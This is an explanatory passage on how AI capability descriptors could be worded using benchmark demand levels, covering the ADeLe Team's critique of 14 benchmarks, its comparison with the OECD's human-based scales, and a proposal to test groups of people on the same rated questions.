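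Existing benchmarks are a poor guide to wording descriptors. Their names are often short descriptors, such as "reasoning" or "mathematics". The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with the demands of their questions. By the team's own criteria, nine of them measured none of the abilities they claimed to measure. These criteria are strict, since an ability counts only if the benchmark covers a range of levels.

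A descriptor based on demand levels might read: "Without tools, correctly answers about half of written natural science questions at level 4.3, if no other demand is higher." A buyer would probably prefer the level at which the system succeeds nine times in ten, which an evaluator could read off the same curve. Either version is a much narrower claim than "has a graduate's knowledge of science", and is much easier to prove wrong.

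Few people, however, would know what a rating such as "level 4.3" means, a problem the OECD wanted to avoid by basing its scales on human abilities. An employer couldn't tell from the rating whether the system knows more than a biologist on staff. The ADeLe Team thinks its own approach is more robust, but accepts that the OECD's is simpler and can be useful to policymakers.

Evaluators could recover some of the comparison with people by giving them the same rated questions. Prunty and colleagues suggest this, but note that one person can answer only a limited number. A full test with 20 questions at each of five levels on 18 scales would have 1,800 questions and take 60 hours at two minutes per question. Different people could answer different parts, which would give a profile for a group such as biology graduates. The descriptor could then still use demand levels, with the group's result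 beside the system's on each scale.
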